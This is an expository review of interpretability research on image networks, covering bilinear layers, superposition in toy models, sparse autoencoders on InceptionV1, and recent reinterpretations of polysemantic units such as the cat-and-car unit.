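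Pearce and colleagues trained networks with one bilinear layer on MNIST. Each digit has up to 512 patterns, but only a few are strong, and keeping a handful lowered accuracy by about 0.01%. For the digit 5, the two strongest positive patterns match the top horizontal stroke in slightly different positions, and the next two match the bottom of the digit. The negative patterns include an upward curve at the top right, where a 5 has its horizontal stroke.

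Some patterns showed that networks trained without random noise in their input relied on stray pixels near the edge of the image. Pearce and colleagues used such pixels to construct masks by hand that, when added to an image, made the network more likely to mistake it for a chosen digit. They could design these masks from the weights alone.

The decomposition is exact, but calling a pattern a "top stroke" is a human judgement that the digit labels can't confirm. Pearce and colleagues acknowledge that a pattern may represent more than one thing. To test the method against a known answer, they trained a bilinear network on Casper's rule. The network consistently had one large positive eigenvalue, whose pattern matched the target "1" and was enough to do the task. They didn't need the hint or the images to interpret it.

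Casper's rule is an especially favourable test for this method. An image gets label 1 when (s − m)² exceeds a threshold, where m is the middle of the range of scores labelled 0, and one bilinear unit with biases can compute that square directly. The result doesn't show that the method would recover a rule that suits the layer less well. Pearce and colleagues also can't apply the method to Casper's original network, because that network isn't bilinear.

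It is unclear how bilinear layers affect accuracy on images, because the digit classifiers were not compared with ReLU versions. The only comparison was in small language models. After the same number of passes through the training data, the loss was 1.337 with bilinear layers and 1.321 with SwiGLU, a common type of layer that keeps a nonlinear function. With equal training time, the losses were 1.337 and 1.336.

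*Weight-based Decomposition* (2024), an earlier paper on the method, suggests retraining existing networks to make their layers bilinear. Pearce and colleagues tried this on a language model with 1.1 billion weights, and its loss rose by about 0.05. An explanation of the retrained network may not apply to the original. *Preserving Bilinear Weight Spectra with a Signed and Shrunk Quadratic Activation Function* (2025) replaces the plain product with another function and finds similar patterns on MNIST, so readable weights may not require a strictly bilinear layer.

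### A microprocessor studied like a brain

Neuroscientists who study brains also have no known correct explanation to check their findings against. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, therefore applied standard neuroscience methods to the MOS 6502, a chip used in early home computers. Engineers understand this chip completely, from its 3,510 transistors to the way it fetches an instruction, carries it out and stores the result. Jonas and Kording used a simulation that reproduced the state of every transistor while the chip started up one of three video games.

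*Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* reports the effect of disabling each transistor in a simulated chip on whether three video games still started. Disabling any of 1,565 transistors had no effect, and disabling any of 1,560 stopped all three games. Another 186 were each necessary for only one game. These transistors perform simple operations, such as parts of an addition, that are not specific to any game, so it would be a mistake to call one of them a *Donkey Kong* transistor. A researcher could make the same mistake about a unit in an image network whose removal harms only one class of photographs.

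The other methods were also misleading or gave little insight. The activity of a few transistors depended strongly on the brightness of the last pixel drawn, although they had no direct role in setting it. A method similar in purpose to PCA reduced the activity of all the transistors to six components. Some of these followed the chip's clock, and another followed its switching between reading and writing memory. These signals are real, but they explain little about how the chip processes information. Even a complete wiring diagram, the equivalent of a network's weights, wasn't enough to recover the chip's design.

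Jonas and Kording caution against generalising from a processor to a brain, and a processor is also quite unlike an image classifier. They studied only the start of each game and couldn't vary the input, so they tested nothing like optimised images or drawn curves. They suggest that removing transistors would have been more informative if they could have made the chip repeat a single operation, and that someone who knew that processors contain adders could have searched for one. Heimersheim and Hobbhahn had both advantages because their network had only one simple task and they knew from the hint what to look for.

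### From a known network to an unknown one

*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) draws on the history of neuroscience to propose principles for moving from observations inside a network to claims about how it works. One principle is that ablation can show that a part is causally relevant, but ablation alone can't show what causal role it plays. To identify the role, researchers should state what operation the part performs and predict where disabling it will have an effect and where it won't.

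The microprocessor experiment showed only that components were relevant. Heimersheim and Hobbhahn came much closer to showing what role components play, because their explanation predicted which images each group of detectors would affect. Researchers can also use this test on networks whose correct explanation is unknown. Using it on a network whose correct explanation is known adds evidence that an explanation that passes can be correct.

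Hu and colleagues also argue that every conclusion depends on how researchers measure. In the digit network, for example, the negative detectors count in favour of label 1, but setting them to zero made the network favour label 1, which by itself would suggest that they count against it. Without other evidence, a researcher studying a network with no known answer could easily have accepted that wrong conclusion.

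Another principle is to check which parts of an explanation stay the same across networks. Casper's network and the bilinear network follow the same rule, but the first computes its labels with 79 detectors and the second needs only one pattern. We therefore can't reliably predict which units a network will use for a rule from knowing that another network follows it.

A single success is also weak evidence of how often a method works. The one-sided 95% lower confidence bound on a method's success rate is 5% after one success in one attempt, and 81% after 14 successes in 14 attempts. These bounds assume that future networks will resemble the ones already solved, and *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), a review of the field, warns that findings from toy networks may not apply to large ones. Bau Lab's *Mech Interp Puzzles* publishes small networks trained on simple tasks, usually one a month, which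 increases the number of test cases but does less to make them resemble future networks.

In tests on larger image networks, the correct explanation is usually known for only part of the network's behaviour. Casper's next competition used an ImageNet classifier with 12 planted trojans, each of which makes the network give a chosen answer when a particular trigger appears in the image. Entrants had to produce pictures that would help people identify the triggers. MIT CSAIL's *Challenges and Prizes* gives the success rate to beat as 49% on eight-option questions, where guessing would score 12.5%. One of the four successful entries set a new record. Such a test measures whether a method can find a planted fault, but not whether it can explain how the network recognises anything else.

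The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit research group, proposes a standard for judging explanations of a network without already knowing the correct one. In *AlgZoo*, ARC treats an explanation as an estimate of the network's loss derived from its mechanism. It compares the accuracy of this estimate with that of an estimate made by running the network on sample inputs, using the same amount of computation. The test networks have fewer than 1,500 weights each, and ARC reports that it fully understands the smallest of them but not the largest.

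## Directions that combine several units

Heimersheim and Hobbhahn began explaining the digit network with two weighted combinations of its 200 hidden units, and Pearce and colleagues needed only one pattern to explain the same rule. Most of the other studies so far describe individual units. That makes sense only if a unit is easier to describe, or matters more to the network's computation, than an arbitrary direction in the same layer.

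### Units against random directions

In *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues questioned whether single units are easier to interpret than random combinations of units. For each of several units, they found the held-out images that activated it most. They then ranked the same held-out set along random directions by v·φ(x), where φ(x) is the list of a layer's activations for image x and v is a list of random weights. In a convolutional digit classifier, the top images for a unit shared a feature such as a round lower stroke, and so did the top images for a random direction. AlexNet gave similar results. Szegedy and colleagues concluded that the information lies in the layer's activations as a whole, and that single units are no better a starting point for interpreting it than random directions.

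They compared the images by eye and gave no scores. They also looked only at the top images, which can make a mixed direction seem pure. In the earlier example, the unit responded to both dogs' faces and car fronts, but its top images didn't show the car fronts because it responded more strongly to dogs' faces.

Bau and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion by counting the concepts that Network Dissection could match. They took the 256 units in the last convolutional layer of an AlexNet trained on places and applied a random rotation, which replaces the units with 256 perpendicular mixtures of them. As mentioned earlier, the number of distinct concepts fell by 80%. Partial rotations reduced it by less. A rotation loses no information, because the next layer could reverse it, so the missing concepts must have depended on the units' own axes. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via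 Network Dissection* (2017) extends the work to a second network, where rotation again reduced the count significantly. For most concepts, the best single unit also matched better than the best rotated direction.

This is stronger evidence than a visual comparison, but it concerns only random directions. A direction chosen to fit a particular concept might still match that concept better than any single unit does.

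### Why a ReLU can favour single units

In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) explain why training might align features with units. If a layer has no ReLU, its units aren't special, because rotating the activations and reversing the rotation in the next layer's weights leaves the network's outputs unchanged. A ReLU acts on each unit separately, so rotating the activations before it can change the result.

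Suppose a layer has two units and has to represent two features, p and q. If each feature has its own unit, p gives (1, 0), q gives (0, 1), and both together give (1, 1). The ReLU leaves all of these unchanged. If the code is rotated by 45 degrees, p gives (0.71, 0.71), q gives (−0.71, 0.71), and both together give (0, 1.41). But q alone at double strength gives (−1.41, 1.41), which the ReLU also turns into (0, 1.41), so the next layer receives the same input in both cases. A large bias would prevent this by keeping the values positive, but then the ReLU would leave every value unchanged.

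Elhage and colleagues call axes that are special in this way a privileged basis. They think such a basis makes features more likely to line up with units, though other pressures can outweigh this effect.

### Three features in two dimensions

One such pressure is a shortage of units. Under the superposition hypothesis, a layer copes with the shortage by giving features overlapping directions. Elhage and colleagues showed that this can happen in a very small network, which compresses a list of n feature values, x, into m numbers, h, and then tries to restore the list:

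h = W·x

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀ·h + b)

Each column of W is one feature's direction, Wᵀ is W with its rows and columns swapped, and b is a list of biases. Training minimises the squared differences between x and x′, weighted by each feature's importance.

Three equally important and equally rare features share two dimensions best when their directions are 120 degrees apart. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with colours: red is (1, 0), green is (−1/2, √3/2) and blue is (−1/2, −√3/2). Each direction has a dot product of 1 with itself and −1/2 with each of the others.

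| Features present | Red, green, blue before the ReLU | After the ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| Red at 1 | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| Red and green at 1 | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| Red at 1, green at 0.4 | 0.8, −0.1, −0.7 | 0.8, 0, 0 |
| All three at 1 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

When only one feature is active, the network recovers it exactly because the ReLU removes the negative interference it causes. When two features are equally active, the network recovers each at half strength. If one is much weaker than the other, the weaker feature disappears. Three equally active features cancel completely.

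Part of this loss comes from the simple decoder the network uses to read the values back. Ivanitskiy and colleagues point out that if at most two of the colours are present, the two numbers in h identify the mixture uniquely, so a more elaborate decoder could restore red and green at full strength. No decoder can do this reliably with three colours present, because different mixtures can produce the same vector. For example, a dark red of (1/3, 0, 0) and a salmon of (1, 2/3, 2/3) both produce (1/3, 0). Whether a layer can hold a set of features therefore depends partly on the decoder. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, include the decoder in their definition of superposition, which requires overlapping directions and a decoder of a stated type that recovers each feature to a stated accuracy.

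Interference is much weaker in a large layer. If n directions of length 1 share d dimensions, the largest overlap between any two, measured by the size of their dot product, is at least

√( (n − d) / (d·(n − 1)) )

If a layer with d units represents n features as directions, and n is greater than d, some directions must overlap. The largest absolute cosine similarity between any two of them is at least √((n − d) / (d(n − 1))). This minimum is 1/2 for three directions in two dimensions, but about 0.04 for 5,120 directions in a layer of 512 units. A slightly negative bias would remove interference that small, but the interference from many active features can add up. For features that are either present or absent, Ivanitskiy and colleagues prove that the ReLU readout can identify nearly all combinations of up to roughly d / log n active features. Their guarantee for every combination requires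 a stricter limit, proportional to √d.

### When sharing pays

Features that share dimensions interfere only when they are present together, whereas leaving a feature out causes an error every time it appears. Suppose three features each have the value 1 with probability p, independently of one another, and 0 otherwise. A network with two dimensions could represent two of them perfectly and always guess p for the third. Its expected squared error would be

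p·(1 − p)

With the triangle, the squared error is 0 when one feature is present, 0.5 when two are and 3 when all three are. The expected error is

0.5 · 3p²(1 − p) + 3 · p³ = 1.5p² + 1.5p³

If each feature is present 1% of the time, leaving one out gives a loss of 0.0099, about 65 times the loss of 0.00015 from sharing. If each is present half the time, sharing gives the larger loss, 0.56 compared with 0.25. The two losses are equal when each feature is present one third of the time.

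This result depends on the ReLU. Without it, a single feature at 1 would leave −0.5 in each of the other two outputs, for a total squared error of 0.5. Elhage and colleagues show that a version of their network without a ReLU never gains by representing more features than it has dimensions.

In one experiment, networks learned to compress five features of unequal importance into two dimensions. When the features were always present, the networks represented the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, the four most important ones formed two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, the directions of all five formed a pentagon. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) studies the same kind of network with equally important features, and describes an intermediate phase in which some features overlap while the network still leaves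 others out.

Whether features share units partly depends on how often they occur together. Toy networks represented features that always appeared together at right angles where there was room, and features that never appeared together in opposite directions. If image networks behave the same way, fur and ears should interfere little with each other, while features that rarely appear in the same photograph should share units. This would fit the observation that one unit responds to both cats and cars.

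Elhage and colleagues say it is very unclear how far their results apply to real networks. They chose the features in advance, and their two-dimensional layer has no ReLU of its own. The vector for green has a negative first number, which a layer ending in a ReLU couldn't output.

### Polysemantic units without superposition

Researchers observe polysemantic units, and superposition is only one possible explanation for them. Shi and colleagues point out that a rotation alone can produce them. If two features are at right angles to each other but at 45 degrees to the units, both units respond to both features, even though the features don't overlap. A researcher could recover these features perfectly by rotating the axes back, but no rotation can do this when there are more features than dimensions. *Understanding AI from the Inside* cites a 2024 result in which polysemantic units arose even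 though there were no more features than units, and stresses that superposition remains a hypothesis in large language models.

The calculation itself may also call for mixed units. A network that needs the product of x and y can use

x·y = ((x + y)² − (x − y)²) / 4

and devote some units to the sum and others to the difference. Each of these units responds to both inputs, even though there are only two quantities to represent. A unit can also seem polysemantic because the observer has missed what its images have in common, like the vertical rails that Broden had no word for.

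Some information may not correspond to a direction. In *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens*, Black, Sharkey and colleagues (2022) multiplied all the activations in one layer of InceptionV1 by the same number, which changes their strength but not their direction. The features in later layers still changed. When the researchers scaled up the activations for a photograph of a cougar, the network classified it as a cheetah.

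Scaling a direction can change its effect because later units have fixed biases. A unit that computes ReLU(a − 2) gives 0 when a is 1, but 1 when a is 3, so tripling the activations turns it on. Black and colleagues therefore propose dividing a layer's possible activations into regions, called polytopes, in which the same later units are on. Inside a region, the rest of the network is linear, and a direction can have a constant meaning. However, the number of regions grows exponentially with the number of units, which makes this approach difficult.

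Black and colleagues don't reject directions altogether. They note that scaling often leads to a related class, and that a cheetah, for example, is still a big cat. They used a copy of InceptionV1 with an extra normalisation step, so the size of the effect may differ in the original network, which the OpenAI group studied.

### Sparse autoencoders on InceptionV1

If features do share units, researchers have to find the features' directions without knowing them in advance. A sparse autoencoder searches for them by approximating each list of activations x as

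x ≈ b + Σ_i f_i(x)·d_i

Here d_i is a learned direction, b is a learned constant, and f_i(x) is the strength of direction i, which the autoencoder computes as a weighted sum of the activations plus a bias, followed by a ReLU. There are usually several times as many directions as units. A standard loss is

loss = ‖x − b − Σ_i f_i(x)·d_i‖² + λ·Σ_i f_i(x)·‖d_i‖

The first term measures how badly the sum reproduces the activations. The second, called the L1 penalty, encourages the autoencoder to use few directions at once, and λ sets its weight. The penalty multiplies each strength by the direction's length, ‖d_i‖, because otherwise training could reduce the penalty just by making the directions longer and the strengths smaller.

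Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, applied this method to the five layers that the OpenAI group had catalogued, using two to eight directions per unit. The training data came from ten positions in each ImageNet photograph, with strong activations sampled more often because most positions, such as those in plain backgrounds, excite the units only weakly. Gorton interpreted the directions using optimised images and photographs from ten levels of activation, so the descriptions don't rest on the strongest responses alone.

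The curve detectors offered the best test because so much was already known about them. Gorton tested how the autoencoder's directions responded to the same kind of drawn curves that the OpenAI group had used. Some directions closely matched the known units. Others responded to curves at several of the orientations that no single unit covered. The network seems to represent these orientations with combinations of units, which inspecting one unit at a time would miss.

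The method also separated some mixed units into simpler parts. The OpenAI group could not classify unit 44 in conv2d1. The autoencoder split it into directions for brightness gradients at various angles, colour contrast and complex Gabor filters. Unit 376 in mixed3b, which responds to boundaries with fur on one side, split into a general boundary detector and one specific to fur.

Unit 359 in mixed3b, which responds to curves in two very different orientations, split less cleanly. It separated mainly into three directions, one for each orientation and a third that responded to both. Gorton suspected that the third was a fault of the autoencoder and trained two more with a larger λ. The double-curve direction became weaker each time, and the two single-curve directions became stronger. This supports the suspicion, but it also shows that the directions found depend on λ, which the researcher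 chooses.

Gorton calls the paper a very early report and presents examples instead of a systematic count. To save computation, the main experiments covered only one branch of each mixed layer, which for mixed3b was the 5×5 branch. A later autoencoder for all of mixed3b showed that many features are spread over several branches. Even the feature most concentrated in the 5×5 branch had only about 80% of its positive weight there. Curve detectors were among the most concentrated, so the main findings still hold, but an autoencoder trained on one branch will miss features that span several. *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders* (2025) reports examples of features spread across layers as well.

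### Splitting a unit by its inputs

Dreyer, Purelku and colleagues, in *PURE*, keep the single unit as the starting point and split it according to the earlier units that excite it. Their assumption is that a unit for dogs and mazes responds to each through a different circuit. For each of the 100 images that excite the unit most, they estimate how much each unit in the layer below contributes:

R_i = A_i · ∂A_k/∂A_i

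The contribution of a unit in the layer below is its activation multiplied by the rate at which the activation of the unit under study changes with it. Suppose the unit under study has a weight of 2 from a fur detector and 2 from a detector for right-angled lines. A dog image with a fur activation of 5 then gives contributions of (10, 0), and a maze image with a line activation of 4 gives (0, 8). K-means clustering sorts the images into groups with similar contributions, and each group becomes a "virtual" unit. A new image joins the group whose average contributions are closest to its own.

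Dreyer and colleagues tested this on the second-to-last layer of three ResNets trained on ImageNet. In a ResNet-50, the method split one unit's images into lipsticks and boars. They used CLIP to check whether image crops within a group resembled one another more than crops from different groups. By this measure, their method did better than clustering images by the activations of the unit's own layer. Those activations depend on everything in the photograph, while the contributions depend mainly on what excites the unit. For a unit that responds to vegetation on the horizon, for example, a passing aeroplane or boat changes the activations but should hardly affect the contributions.

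No people judged the results, and Dreyer and colleagues acknowledge that they treat CLIP as an ideal substitute for human judges. K-means, when set to find two groups, produces two whether or not the unit has two meanings. Because the method uses only the top 100 images, it can also miss a feature that excites the unit less strongly. *Spectral Superposition* (2026) describes a related method by Hesse and colleagues, which changes the network by replacing one polysemantic channel with several, each responding to a single concept.

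### Reconstruction error and dictionary size

A sparse autoencoder never reproduces a layer exactly, and the L1 penalty causes part of the error. Suppose the input x is a single direction of length 1 at strength 1, and the autoencoder gives it strength f. If the penalty has weight λ, the loss is (1 − f)² + λf, which is smallest at f = 1 − λ/2. With λ = 0.2, the autoencoder gives a strength of 0.9, and it would drop any lone feature weaker than 0.1. The network can still use whatever the reconstruction leaves out, but an explanation based on the learned directions doesn't cover it.

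*Insights on Galaxy Evolution from Interpretable Sparse Feature Networks* (2025) argues that a sparse autoencoder's two layers are too few to turn dense activations into a few sparse ones accurately. It proposes building sparse features into the network from the start. This avoids the problem but can't explain an existing network. Sparse autoencoders still reproduced activations more accurately than older methods with the same number of active directions when Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025) compared them on four large vision networks in *Archetypal SAE*.

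The features an autoencoder finds also depend on how many directions it has. In the colour example, red and green together give the vector (0.5, 0.87). With three directions, the autoencoder must use both red and green at strength 1, for a penalty of 2λ. With a fourth, it can learn (0.5, 0.87) as a single direction and use it at strength 1, which reduces the penalty to λ. This lowers the loss but adds yellow to the list of features, although the network was built with only three. Whether the reduction justifies using a direction for yellow depends on how often red and green appear together in the data. Shi and colleagues warn of a different failure, in which an autoencoder scores well while splitting one of the network's features into several directions.

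### Different runs, different directions

Two training runs of an autoencoder can find different directions even when the data and all the settings are the same. Fel and colleagues trained each autoencoder four times, changing only the random seed. They matched the directions from two runs as closely as possible and averaged the cosine similarity of the pairs, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles. For a common type of autoencoder on the vision transformer DINOv2, the average was about 0.5. As a first approximation, they take this to mean that half the concepts reappear and half are new. However, the average would also be 0.5 if every direction had moved by 60 degrees, in which case none of the original concepts would have reappeared exactly.

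Their remedy is to require every direction to be a weighted average of activations that real images produce. They report that this makes runs about as consistent as those of older methods, without worsening reconstruction. Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *Ablating Archetypes*, dispute the explanation because all the runs began with the same directions, computed by clustering the data, and so agreed perfectly before training. When Brzozowski and Chung gave runs on a small language model different random starts, the average distance between two runs after 50 million tokens of text was about 0.35 with the new method and 0.17 with an ordinary autoencoder, where 0 means identical directions.

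Brzozowski and Chung also found a flaw in the similarity measurement that applies to image networks. Activations often have a large average that every image shares, so directions computed from them all point partly the same way, and two unrelated sets of directions could look somewhat alike. In DINOv2, the average similarity between different cluster centres fell from 0.30 to about 0 when they subtracted this average. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) sets a stricter standard, which is that independent runs with unlimited data should give nearly the same directions and strengths, apart from their order and sign. Older dictionary-learning methods often meet this standard, but several properties of sparse autoencoders make this harder for them.

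The autoencoder runs that gave different results were for networks much larger than InceptionV1. Gorton's curve directions fit into a family of units that researchers already knew, so they are unlikely to be an accident of one run. The case for less familiar directions would be stronger if they reappeared in runs with different random starts.

### Do the directions belong to the network?

Even if several runs found the same directions, that wouldn't show that the network uses them. An autoencoder learns from a layer's activations without using the weights that lead out of the layer. If cows and grass appear together in nearly every photograph, a single direction for both could be the most efficient way to reproduce the activations, even if later layers treat cows and grass separately. That direction would accurately describe a pattern in the photographs, but not how the network processes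 them.

Shi and colleagues cite experiments by Korznikov and colleagues in which autoencoders whose directions could barely move from their random starting values scored nearly as well as fully trained ones on several standard evaluations. Thirteen years after Szegedy and colleagues found that random directions looked meaningful, a high score can still come from directions that training has hardly changed. Researchers who report a high score therefore need to compare it with the score for nearly random directions.

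Researchers can also test a direction as they would a unit, by changing its strength and measuring how the output changes. *Interpretable and Testable Vision Features via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), which studies the vision transformers CLIP and DINOv2, requires an explanation to make sense to people, to be testable in controlled experiments and to allow precise changes to the network's behaviour. Gorton's drawn curves are good evidence of what excites the new curve directions, but they don't show whether InceptionV1's later layers use those directions to recognise anything.

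## How depth, width and architecture affect what can be read

Gorton searched for directions in InceptionV1's early layers. Later layers are wider and have many more layers before them, and both differences make their weights harder to read.

### Counting weights and paths

Two layers of 500 units connected by 3×3 filters have 500 × 500 × 9 = 2.25 million weights between them. At one second per weight, reading them all would take 625 hours. Doubling both layers to 1,000 units gives 9 million weights, four times as many. InceptionV1's first two layers have 64 units each and are connected by 1×1 filters, so there are only 4,096 weights between them.

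The number of paths grows even faster. A path of k steps passes through one unit in each of k + 1 layers, so if every layer has n units, there are n^(k+1) paths, without counting the different positions in each filter. With 500 units per layer, there are 125 million two-step paths. Doubling the width multiplies the number of paths by 2^(k+1), which is 8 for two steps and 2,048 for ten.

To keep the analysis manageable, researchers follow only the largest weights. For example, they explained the car detector in mixed4c using three of its input units. However, the many small weights may also matter.

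Polysemantic units further increase the number of connections to interpret. Olah and colleagues point out that a connection between two units with five meanings each amounts to 25 connections, which a researcher can't consider individually. A path through three such units represents 125 combinations of meanings.

Depth causes a separate problem, because a researcher can interpret weights beyond the first layer only after naming their inputs. Suppose that a researcher names units correctly 90% of the time, that the errors are independent, and that one wrong name spoils the explanation. A chain of four names is then correct 66% of the time, and a chain of eleven only 31%. Checking each name against photographs reduces this risk, but the checks also become harder with depth. An experimenter can draw curves that vary in orientation and radius, but can't vary a breed of dog in the same way because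 no short list of measurements describes it.

### Why the late layers seemed unreadable

*A guided tour of the first five layers of InceptionV1* gives three reasons early layers are easy to study: they are close to the input, their circuits are only a few layers deep, and they have relatively few units. None of these applies to mixed5b, the last convolutional layer, which has 1,024 units.

In its layer-by-layer appendix, *Feature Visualization* recommends mixed4c as probably the most rewarding layer to explore first. It reports that units reacting to several unrelated things first appear one block later, in mixed4d. It also reports that many units in mixed4e either distinguish particular animal species or react to several concepts, though these concepts usually still look alike.

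Nick Cammarata recalls in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026) that he and his colleagues originally found almost no interpretable units in the layer mixed5b. Cammarata helped to lead the curve research at OpenAI and now works at the interpretability company Goodfire. The Chinese technology journalist 高 (2026), in *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见*, puts the usual estimate of interpretable units at about 5%. Researchers usually attributed this to superposition, but Cammarata now blames the network's design and the tools used to study it.

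### Marks that the design leaves on the weights

Some patterns in a network's weights come from its architecture rather than from anything it has learned to recognise. In InceptionV1's last convolutional layer, the OpenAI group found filters whose weights form horizontal stripes, a pattern they called weight banding. They suspected that the stripes compensate for the next step, which averages each channel over all positions and so discards information about location.

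Stripes could help a network distinguish top from bottom after averaging. Suppose a channel has three positions, one above another, and outputs 1 where there is sky. Sky at the top gives 1, 0, 0, and sky at the bottom gives 0, 0, 1, so the average is 1/3 in both cases. A filter with weights 1, 0, −1 from top to bottom gives 1 for the first and −1 for the second. The ReLU turns the −1 into 0, so the averages now differ. When the group trained a network on photographs turned by 90 degrees, the stripes turned as well. Someone who didn't know about the averaging step could easily mistake such a unit for a detector of horizontal stripes.

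Splitting a layer into separate branches can lead related features to group in the same branch, which is called branch specialisation. AlexNet splits its early layers into two halves so that the network fits on two graphics processors. After training, one half of the first layer contained mostly colourless edge filters, and the other half mostly colour filters. InceptionV1's curve detectors are similarly concentrated in the 5×5 branch of mixed3b. This grouping makes related units easier to find and compare, but it partly reflects which connections the architecture allows.

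### The cat and car unit

Unit 55 in mixed4e, which responds to cats' faces, cats' legs and car fronts, is the best-known example of a polysemantic unit. In 2020, Olah and colleagues considered whether these three things might share some subtle feature and concluded that they did not, because the optimised images showed a cat's eyes and whiskers, furry legs, and shiny car fronts.

Cammarata now thinks that the unit detects a V shape. In an account quoted by the blogger thezvi in *I Can See Everything*, Cammarata says he opened a grid of cat and car pictures that he had seen hundreds of times, spent a few seconds asking what one thing they could all show, and saw the V. A cat's face narrows to a point, and so does the front of a car seen at an angle.

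A quickly formed idea about what a unit detects needs testing, and 高 describes two methods that Cammarata's team used. They made new optimised images, keeping the ascent close to the activations that real photographs produce. They also looked at what raises and lowers the unit's activation. Foxes' faces, jets of flame, pointed car fronts and V-shaped sprays from a fireboat raised it, while round faces, balls and wheels lowered it. HeadTopics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* adds two more images that excite the unit, the corner of a pool table and the nose of a bullet train. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* mentions two that don't, a dobermann's face and a snail's shell.

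Only some of these images help to decide between the two descriptions.

| Image | Response if the unit detects only cats and cars | Response if it detects V shapes | Reported response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corner of a pool table | No | Yes | Yes |
| Nose of a bullet train | No | Yes | Yes |
| V-shaped flame | No | Yes | Yes |
| Snail's shell | No | No | No |
| Dobermann's face | No | Depends on what counts as a V | No |

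The first three favour the V shape, and the snail's shell fits both descriptions. The dobermann is a difficult case because many people would call its long muzzle pointed, so "V shape" needs a more exact definition before it can predict responses reliably. The label may also be too broad, and measuring recall wouldn't detect that. Tests with drawn Vs of different widths and angles, like the drawings used to test curve detectors, would show how much of the response depends on fur or shiny paint.

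The images that lower the unit's value help describe its weights, but the ReLU passes the same zero to later layers whether the image contained a wheel or merely lacked a V.

According to 高, the original pictures misled researchers because gradient ascent takes shortcuts. ImageNet contains so many cats and dogs that an image optimised to excite the unit also acquires whiskers and fur, which researchers then mistook for what the unit detects. If so, the optimised images included the kind of irrelevant detail they are supposed to leave out.

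高 quotes Cammarata as saying that the unit doesn't recognise cats or cars at all. Cammarata has since moderated this claim. According to a 30 October revision reported by HeadTopics, the unit still detects both, and the V shape is their common feature.

The revised version would fit a unit that computes

ReLU(3·V + fur + paint − 2)

where each input is 1 if present and 0 otherwise. A cat's pointed face gives 3 + 1 − 2 = 2, and so does a shiny pointed car front. The corner of a pool table gives 1. A round furry head gives 0, and so does the side of a shiny car. "Cats and cars" correctly describes what excites this unit most, while "V shape" describes what any image must contain to excite it.

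A unit that adds the output of a cat detector to that of a car detector would, by contrast, respond to a cat with a round face but not to the pool table. The weights leading into unit 55 could help distinguish the two designs. Cats' legs, the third item in the 2020 description, fit the V shape less obviously than the faces do.

### The car feature among the dog units

In the other classic example, the car detector in mixed4c passes its signal to next-layer units that seemed to detect mostly dogs. Cammarata writes that he and Olah found this circuit in 2019. He says they interpreted it as the network storing the car feature in spare capacity so that later units could recover it.

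Recovering the car feature would require a later unit with suitable weights. Suppose that a car excites each of four dog units at 0.5, while a dog excites just one of them at 1. A later unit that gives all four a weight of 1 and has a bias of −1 outputs 2 − 1 = 1 for the car and 1 − 1 = 0 for the dog, so it detects cars even though none of its inputs does. If the network does spread the car feature across dog units in this way, it should contain something that recovers it. Cammarata now says that nothing reads the combination.

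His new interpretation is that the supposed dog units detect pose. He reports that his team used automated agents to trace gradients through the circuit and remove parts of it, and concluded that the units respond to an object that faces the camera squarely, with its two sides symmetrical. The signal from a car picks up this pose information and then continues into circuits for classifying cars and dogs. In a passage that thezvi quotes, Cammarata counts more than a hundred such units in InceptionV1, each responding to a pose that cars, dogs and other objects share.

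ImageNet has many more dogs than cars, so the ascent got stuck on dog-like pictures and the optimised images again showed dogs. The earlier example of a unit that computes max(a·x, b·x) shows how this could happen even if the unit responds no more strongly to dogs than to cars. If eight dog patterns and one car pattern excite a unit equally, and a random starting image is equally likely to lead to any of the nine, eight out of nine runs would produce a dog.

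Pose detectors are plausible in this network, which also has separate pathways for heads that face left and right. If the units do detect pose, they should respond less to cars seen from the side, and removing them should affect the recognition of cars seen from the front.

It is harder to show that no later unit recovers a hidden car feature, because several units could recover it together. A later car detector might also take input from many pose units even if no feature was hidden. The two cases differ in whether each input is meaningful on its own, for example as a sign that the object faces forward, or only the sum is. Cammarata adds that he knows of no other published circuit of the kind he and Olah described. This weakens the original case for superposition in InceptionV1, but few people have looked for such circuits by hand.

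### Retraining InceptionV1 with a newer design

In 2020, Olah and colleagues hoped to deal with polysemantic units either by "unfolding" a network into purer features or by training networks that don't develop such units. Sparse autoencoders take the first approach. Cammarata's main experiment is closer to the second, although he didn't train for interpretability. He retrained InceptionV1 with the same size and training data, but with architectural improvements that engineers had developed to help deep layers learn. He reports that 99% to 100% of the units in the last layer are easy to interpret, and that the network is broadly readable throughout.

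Cammarata attributes the mess in the original InceptionV1 to architectural problems that made its late layers "overflow". 高 gives ConvNeXt as an example of a modern design whose last layer is readable. ConvNeXt blocks add their input to their output, so a feature can pass through unchanged. The original InceptionV1 has no such connections, so each block has to recompute any features that later blocks use. This may be one reason its late layers ran short of capacity.

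He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes and found them broadly readable at every size. Where a small network might have one unit for many kinds of car, a larger one has separate units for specific kinds. If this holds generally, widening a network adds units to read but makes each one easier to describe. The number of possible paths would still grow as before.

Comparing 99% with the earlier figure of almost none overstates the effect of the design, because the tools for interpreting units also changed. 高 reports that the new tools make many more units readable in the original InceptionV1 as well. But Cammarata finds that retraining the original architecture still produces messy late layers, so better tools don't explain all of the improvement.

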